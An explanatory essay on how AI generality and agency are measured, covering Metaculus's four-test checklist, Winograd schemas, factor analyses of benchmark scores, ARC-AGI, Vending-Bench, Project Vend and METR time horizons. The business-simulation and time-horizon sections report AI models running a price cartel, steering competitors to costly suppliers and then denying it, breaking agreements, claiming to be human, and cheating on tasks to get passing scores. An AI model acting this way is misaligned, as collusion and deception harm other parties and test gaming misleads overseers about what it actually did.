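An exam covers one subject or a few, and a system can do well on it while failing at nearly everything else. GeoS could do nothing but SAT geometry, and Llama2-7B did far better on medical licensing questions than on SAT Math. A harder exam has the same limitation, because it still samples one kind of task. Measuring generality therefore takes several different tests and a way to combine the results. People have combined them by setting a pass mark on each test, by looking for a single factor behind all the scores, and by adding up points for separate abilities.

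### A checklist of four tests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. An older wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called such a system an artificial general intelligence. The system has to be a single unified piece of software that can do the following.

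1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

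Metaculus wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, with a somewhat lower bar than full parity with people. It describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. This slightly overstates what a typical person can do, since one task requires a 75th-percentile score, which three quarters of students don't reach.

The tests have little in common, so a program built for one of them would be useless for the others. In the Turing test, a judge can raise any subject and is trying to expose the machine. The Winograd schemas require everyday knowledge that textbooks leave out, and the SAT pages combine mathematics with reading print and diagrams. Montezuma's Revenge is the only one of the four in which the system has to learn during the test. Points are rare in the game, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no feedback until it has explored a good deal.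 The game is also the only test that requires a long series of actions.

### How language models solved the Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with a test made up of sentences like the parade-permit one that Dennett borrowed from Terry Winograd. He expected the new test to be easier to mark and harder to game. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe the test's later history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the test with Levesque.

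A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two, and the change reverses what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The machine gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and picks between the two answers. People score close to 100%, while guessing scores 50% on average, as does any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun.

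The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a machine could solve without common sense. They rejected one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or carcinogenic), since pills can't be pregnant. They rejected another about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Good schemas were hard to write, and Davis managed about three an hour.

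Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the main set of schemas, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both groups used language models trained first on a huge amount of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun problems. Earlier teams had tried to write the necessary facts about the world as rules, which worked badly on new examples.

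Kocijan and colleagues conclude that their test was easy to mark and easy for people, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people do. A model might use the fact that small things fit into large containers to resolve a pronoun, yet fail to use it for anything else. The schemas also covered only part of common sense, and hardly touched on matters such as knitting, farming or what one person knows about another's beliefs. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that scores dropped significantly once they corrected for lenient marking, leftover clues and leaks from the training data.

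Critics had predicted this before any machine came close to solving the challenge. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that it would lead clever engineers to look for tricks that solved one narrow problem. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that year that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge.

Kocijan and colleagues were writing about systems from 2022 and earlier, so some of what they say about language models is out of date, but their verdict on the test still holds. The first system to score above 90% could choose between two nouns but could not hold a conversation, so passing was poor evidence of broader ability. A later model with the same score can do far more, but that doesn't make the score better evidence.

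### Has any system met all four criteria?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

Each of the three is open to some dispute. GPT-3 is a doubtful choice for the schemas. The question requires 90% on a robust set such as WinoGrande, and OpenAI reported only 87.5% for GPT-4, a much better model. A current model would very probably pass.

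GPT-4's SAT score of 700 was far above the 600 that Metaculus gives as the 75th percentile for 2016. But the question's older wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes more, and outsiders can't check. Later copies of the question drop this limit, so there is little reason to doubt that current models qualify under them.

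The Turing test is the most disputed of the four criteria. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, well above the half needed for the Loebner silver medal, but most of its judges made small talk, while judges in past Loebner contests tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest criterion because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows commercial chatbots could ask for something they are trained to refuse, and a polite refusal would reveal the machine.

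The unified-system rule makes Mollick's count less impressive, because he names three different models. It would probably not change his answer much, though, since GPT-4.5 could presumably have handled the SAT and the schemas too. The rule matters more for the Atari game. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, and to report its progress and identify objects while it plays. This excludes a chatbot connected to a separate game-playing program. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a chatbot that writes such a program itself. Writing the program would be a considerable achievement, but the program would be playing the game instead of the chatbot.

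The rule also has a loophole. A company could train one language model specifically on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model could then talk about all three, but it might be no better than before at anything else. Any published checklist has this weakness, and it is easy to exploit when the list has only four items.

In late 2025, the median forecast from 1,516 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was November 2027. They gave a 25% chance to a date before mid-December 2025 and a 25% chance to one after June 2032. By July 2026 the question was still open and the median had slipped to August 2028, even though models had improved a lot. Part of the uncertainty may be about whether anyone will run these particular tests. Under the older wording, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle any disagreement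 about a claimed success.

### One factor behind many scores

A checklist treats each test separately. Psychologists who study human intelligence look instead at whether people who do well on one test also do well on others. They usually do, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence.

Suppose many language models take three tests, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.8. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes 3 units of variance in total. Then we add up each model's three scores and divide by √3, so that the weights have a standard length. The variance of this combined score is

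(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. One number per model therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units, or about 87%. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 1 unit, or 33%. Factor analysis is a related method that also separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. In studies of people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

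A general factor describes differences between models, so a strong one doesn't show that any model can do a wide range of things. If every model scored between 1% and 5% on all three tests, the correlations could still be 0.8. A test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything, so the factor wouldn't reveal a complete inability that all the models share.

Some psychologists accept that a group of weak models could have "artificial general intelligence". *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) describes a proposal to use the term for the pattern of correlations among test scores, whatever the level of ability. This is a coherent way to borrow a term from psychology, but the correlations don't show how many kinds of task a system can do.

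### What the factor studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text). Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so the same training could help one ability and harm another. The equations fitted the data rather poorly, as one might expect with so few models, although a second statistical method gave similar factors.

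Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, selected from 3,862 on a public leaderboard, many of which were near-copies of each other. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, specialised knowledge and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores.

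Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They also point out that the tests were nearly all verbal, which probably made the general factor look stronger. The choice of tests may also explain much of the difference from the three-factor result of Burnell and colleagues, whose tests, unlike Ilić and Gignac's, included next-word prediction.

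*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. It treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor changes over time. Across 19 models scored on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he analysed periods separately, using four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised.

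| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

The evidence for a recent fall is thin. The 64% comes from four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. When he added models one at a time and kept the older ones in the sample, the first component never dropped below 90% on the same four benchmarks. The larger 2026 study also found only one factor.

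### Whether the factor is only size

If someone tested children aged 4 to 14 in arithmetic, vocabulary and throwing a ball, all the scores would correlate, because older children are better at all three. The general factor would mostly reflect age. Something similar could be true of language models, because companies have trained each generation with more computing power, larger networks and more text, all of which improve nearly every score.

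When Kearns included model size in his equations, the dominant factor disappeared, which suggests that the factor largely reflected size. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and at about 0.5 with each of the other two factors.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability, so size leaves most of the variation unexplained. Adding parameters helped most up to about 10 billion and much less after that. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of training, because a small network trained on a lot of text may have used as much computing power as a large one trained on little.

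Krakauer tried to remove the effect of steady progress by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, so the factor doesn't only reflect newer models being better. It could still reflect computing power, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in how much was used to train them.

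A factor that only reflected computing power would still be useful for prediction as long as companies kept using that power in the same way, but it would be much weaker evidence of a common ability inside the models. If a company used its next increase in computing power entirely for mathematics, the old correlations might no longer hold.

### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the same psychological research differently in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analyses of people's test results to divide human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, is a leading developer of the theory.

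They chose ten areas and gave each one 10% of the total.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that has to meet several conditions | 0% | 7% |
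| Working memory | Put a short list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
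| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions, so that companies can't train on the answers. A person has to judge whether a model can do each task, and the researchers accept that different people might reach different totals. The scores date from October 2025, and several newer models are much stronger than GPT-5.

The profile shows weaknesses that an exam would miss. For example, neither model got any points for storing new long-term memories. Users often hide this weakness by pasting everything relevant into the conversation, such as all the code for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". It works for a while, but they argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Factor analysis would have missed this weakness if every model in the sample had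 scored zero.

The total score is easier to criticise than the profile because it weights every ability equally. It is hard to see why speed should count as much as reasoning, or why seeing and hearing should account for ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues but weights the abilities very differently. Half of its generality score comes from sensory and motor ability, so a model with no points there and full marks in everything else would get only 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure minds, not the quality of a robot's hands. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026),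 the psychological model they drew on lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, and they excluded six.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores 90% in total but can't store memories at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A geometric mean would prevent this by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, so that a single zero makes the result zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide the progress between them.

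A more basic problem is that the ten areas come from studying differences between people. Nobody has shown that language models' abilities divide in the same way (a question of measurement invariance), and Ilić and Gignac did not find the four human abilities they looked for. Psychologists could treat memory as one ability among many because all healthy adults form new memories. A machine may not be able to form them at all, so memory could matter much more than its one-tenth weight in the score implies.

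The score also measures very little of an AI's agency. Planning, defined as devising a series of actions to achieve a goal, counts for 1% of the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition omits autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. An AI could therefore get 100% without starting anything on its own.

### Definitions that do not start from people

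In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention people. It imagines an agent that acts in an environment and collects rewards there, and then adds up its results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more.

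An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that got every reward in the first and none in the second would score 0.125 across the two, while an agent with the opposite results would score about 0.001.

The formula covers both range and the pursuit of a goal, since an agent has to earn rewards in many different environments to score well, though it doesn't choose what the rewards are for. Nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. The program's length also depends on the programming language, so a different language could change which agent scores higher. Researchers can only approximate the score with a sample of environments, which they have to choose, much as an exam board chooses questions.

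Chollet objects to most tests because they measure skill. As Krakauer summarises it, a developer can produce skill with enough training data, even if the system has no general ability to reason. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, taking built-in knowledge into account. Two programs that reach the same level at chess would get the same score, even if one needed a hundred games and the other ten million. By this definition the first is more intelligent, provided its makers didn't build in more knowledge of chess.

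He designed ARC-AGI-1 to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing a lot of history or chemistry doesn't help.

The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. Large language models did worse than that for years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024 with an enormous amount of computing per puzzle. By July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified scores of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the latter at 52 cents per puzzle.

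ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, came out in March 2025, when the leading language models scored in the low single digits. Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and newer models have probably scored higher. ARC Prize has since moved on to interactive games with ARC-AGI-3.

These results are impressive because each puzzle has its own rule, so the models can't simply look up the answer. But the format is no longer new. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and a company can generate as many similar ones as it likes. Chollet's definition requires subtracting the benefit of this practice, which nobody outside the companies can measure. The scores may still reflect better reasoning, but when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, models that had done well on the first set did very badly on the second, which suggests that at least some of their skill was specific to the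 first set.

### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, four researchers at the University of California San Diego look at much of the same evidence and argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

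Chen and colleagues' evidence includes GPT-4.5's Turing test result, gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and help with proving new theorems. In the passage that Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces, they also mention solutions to problems from PhD exams, and readers who preferred stories by language models to those by expert writers. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees. They criticise sceptics who raise the standard each time a model meets it and always predict failure just beyond what models can already do.

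That complaint is fair against anyone who accepted a test and rejected it only after a machine passed. It applies less well to critics of the Winograd schemas, who stated their objections years before any machine passed.

The achievements on the list also came from different systems. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, while the companies' olympiad medals came from other models. The case would be stronger if all the results came from a single system, as the Metaculus rule requires, and making it that way is easier now than in February 2026, when the comment appeared.

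The comment and *A Definition of AGI* came out four months apart, yet the former found human-level intelligence and the latter gave the latest model 57%. They disagree less about what the models could do than about whether a large gap in a model's abilities rules out general intelligence. A person with severe amnesia who can't form new memories may still reason, talk and do mathematics, and it would be odd to deny that she has general intelligence. This supports Chen and colleagues' view. But she would struggle to live alone or keep a job, and many people who ask whether AI has reached a human level want to know about the abilities those things require.

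Another possible objection is that comparing results treats a person and a model as two black boxes, even though people designed the model and know that it learned by predicting text. But researchers still need to test models, because knowing how a model learned doesn't tell them everything it learned to do.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. The difference matters because AGI has other meanings, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which also requires a high degree of autonomy. A model that can answer hard questions in fifty subjects has a good claim to general intelligence in the ordinary sense, but it may not be able to run a project for a month.

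## Measuring agency with tasks instead of questions

The most direct way to find out whether an AI can carry out a project is to give it one. Several tests now give an AI system a goal, some tools and time to work, then score what it gets done.

### The parts of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) lists four characteristics that add to a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else.

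- It can reach a goal without detailed instructions on how to do so.
- Its actions affect the world directly, with no person approving or carrying out each one.
- It acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate agency. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the summary, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agents, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

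Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on each of their dimensions. Autonomy runs from a system that can act only as a person dictates to one that needs no oversight. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and where it acts, so the same degree of control counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises when a system has to break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 on all three scales, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for goal complexity. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. AlphaGo gets only 2 for goal complexity because winning at Go is a single goal, though winning surely takes more planning than most chatbot answers do.

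The three human tests cover the four characteristics very unevenly.

| | SAT | Bar exam | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working from loose instructions | No, each question fixes the task | A little, in the practical tasks | Yes, unless the prompt supplies the method |
| Acting without approval | No | No | Only by sending messages |
| Pursuing a goal | One question at a time | For up to 90 minutes | For one conversation |
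| Planning over time | Hardly | Dividing up the time for a long answer | Keeping a story consistent |

Exams test even less agency when an AI takes them. Katz and colleagues split up the bar exam's written questions for GPT-4, which removed some of the planning. A wrong answer in an exam also loses marks but has little effect on what follows, whereas a shopkeeper who buys the wrong stock has less money to spend the next day.

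### Tests modelled on jobs and errands

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. An AI would have to do the jobs people do for pay, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of jobs it could do acceptably. Nilsson hoped for systems that people could teach a job, as they teach a new employee, rather than a separate program for every occupation. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come close to his idea, but they test pieces of jobs with full instructions, so they don't test whether an AI can notice what needs doing, which is part of most jobs.

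Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The instruction is loose and the actions are physical, but the plan takes only minutes. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a robot might know exactly what to do but drop the mug, which would tell us about its dexterity and little about its agency.

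Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to choose a product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, though people could approve some steps and sign the contracts. The task covers all four characteristics above, at least in part.

But profit also depends on luck. In a fair game of chance, a gambler who starts with $100,000 and plays until she has either $1 million or nothing will succeed one time in ten. If ten companies each ran Suleyman's test once, with AIs that did no better than this gambler, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. An AI could also pass through fraud. Most people couldn't multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a failure wouldn't show that an AI had less agency than a person.

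Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed the Turing-AGI test in early 2026. The test-taker, either an AI or a skilled person, gets a computer with a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of remote work. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person would. Because the judge can choose any job, a company can't prepare its AI for the test as it could for Metaculus' published list of four tests. The training period also shows whether the AI can learn. But each trial would be expensive and would sample only one job. The judge also assigns all the work, so the test doesn't show whether the AI would find useful work for itself.

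### A simulated vending machine

Running a business is a convenient test because performance can be measured in money and each decision affects the next. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers with a search engine, order by email, set prices and collect the takings. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about them. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. For physical jobs such as restocking, the model gave written instructions to a second program.

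A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each step was easy, but it was hard to keep going for months of simulated time. The model had access to only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history and had to rely on notes for the rest.

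| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each of the nine models had five runs, and four models finished with less than $500 on average. The comparison with people is weak because only one person played, once, for five hours.

The same model could do very well in one run and fail badly in another. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It then announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain such failures, since they had no clear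 connection with when the model's 30,000-token memory filled up.

Newer models do much better on a harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average bank balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out earlier that year, it led with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would bring in about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

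A bank balance also depends on what a model will do to make money. In a version with competing machines, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. In a later trial, three models agreed on prices by email and then broke their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements for Claude Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

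Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and made less money. It may have been worse at business, but it may also have passed up profits that its predecessors took by deception, and the balance alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*AutoVend* (2026), another vending machine simulation, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some newer business simulations therefore score separate skills, or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

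### Shops with real customers

Anthropic also let Claude run a small real shop in its San Francisco office. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were loose. Claude was told that it owned a vending machine and had to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. According to The Decoder, Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on the office's messaging system. Claude lost money on its first attempt, in 2025. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer.

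Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools. The shopkeeper could see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

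Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two AIs sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Customers could still manipulate the AIs running the shop. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee made unsupported claims about the votes, and the shopkeeper announced that a colleague had been elected the actual chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, and both AIs were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal, Claude started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles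 of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

The shop also did not fully test whether Claude could act without approval. Anthropic gave it no way to pay for purchases, so that it had to check with a person every time. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

Backlund and Petersson went further in April 2026, when they opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they gave it $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna, which ran on Claude, designed the shop, chose the stock and hired two people. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got one of the two to come in at the last minute. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that the founders helped with the lease and permits.

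Apart from the tenfold return, this is close to Suleyman's test. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGate report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It is hard to say how much Luna's decisions contributed, because the rent alone is $90,000 a year, the founders had never expected much profit, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

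### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, avoids the noise in business results by using many separate tasks, mostly in software. It summarises an AI's results as a time horizon, which is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

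1. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The AI attempts the same tasks, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to show how the AI's success rate falls as the human time rises.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

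We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time people take, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls. Suppose an AI gets these results.

| Time people take | Tasks the AI completes |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

A curve with h equal to two hours and k equal to 1 fits all five. It gives a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. For anyone who needs the AI to succeed 99% of the time, the horizon is only 73 seconds.

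The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposes that an AI might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Longer tasks would then be harder only because they give the AI more chances to fail. With a half-life of two hours, the AI would complete 6% of eight-hour tasks rather than 20%, so the choice of curve matters most for the long tasks that people care about.

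Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long. They estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The AI might finish such a task in ten minutes or take all day, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can work unattended for two hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

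The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analyses METR's results on 228 tasks and describes the method as a form of item response theory that uses human time as the measure of difficulty. Human time predicted difficulty for AI well overall, but the relation had a noticeable kink between two and 30 minutes. Human time may be a much worse predictor outside METR's tasks. Ord notes that AI fails at some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve in moments, and that machines can quickly do some jobs that would take people an extremely long time.

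Completing these tasks is evidence of some parts of agency. An AI has to use tools and recover from its own mistakes to complete the long ones, and Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the progress to improvements in both. But somebody has already chosen the goal and stated it precisely enough for software to check the result. A task can also take a person eight hours because it has hundreds of similar steps, which require persistence but little planning.

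METR's tests contain too few long tasks to measure the newest models well, so it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate rule. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

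The spread looks less strange in light of the formula. With k equal to 1, the three horizons imply success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on 16-hour tasks. The last two rates differ by only 12 percentage points, yet one horizon is almost four times the other. When a model completes nearly every task in the test, a few disputed results can move the estimated horizon by weeks of human work.

### Games without instructions

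Unlike the tests so far, ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 requires the AI to work out the goal for itself. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game that the player has never seen, with no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the agency it tests into exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The use of unfamiliar games follows from Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills.

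In keeping with that view, the score depends on how many actions a player uses as well as the share of games it wins. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents counting actions as a way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. A player that presses buttons at random until something works should score badly even if it eventually finishes.

In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) doubts that the games require much exploration. He reports that simple strategies can get through all 25 public games, 10 of them in a single blind step. This is hard to reconcile with his other results, in which random play scored zero and his own system solved only four games. ARC Prize's verified scores, however, come from unpublished games, and Liew accepts that the 55 private games are a genuine test.

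In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game.

Even the higher score measures only part of what people mean by setting a goal. In each game, the player has to discover a hidden objective chosen by the designer, much as a new employee works out from hints what her boss wants. No score on these games would show whether a model can decide that a different project would be more worthwhile.

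### The model and its harness

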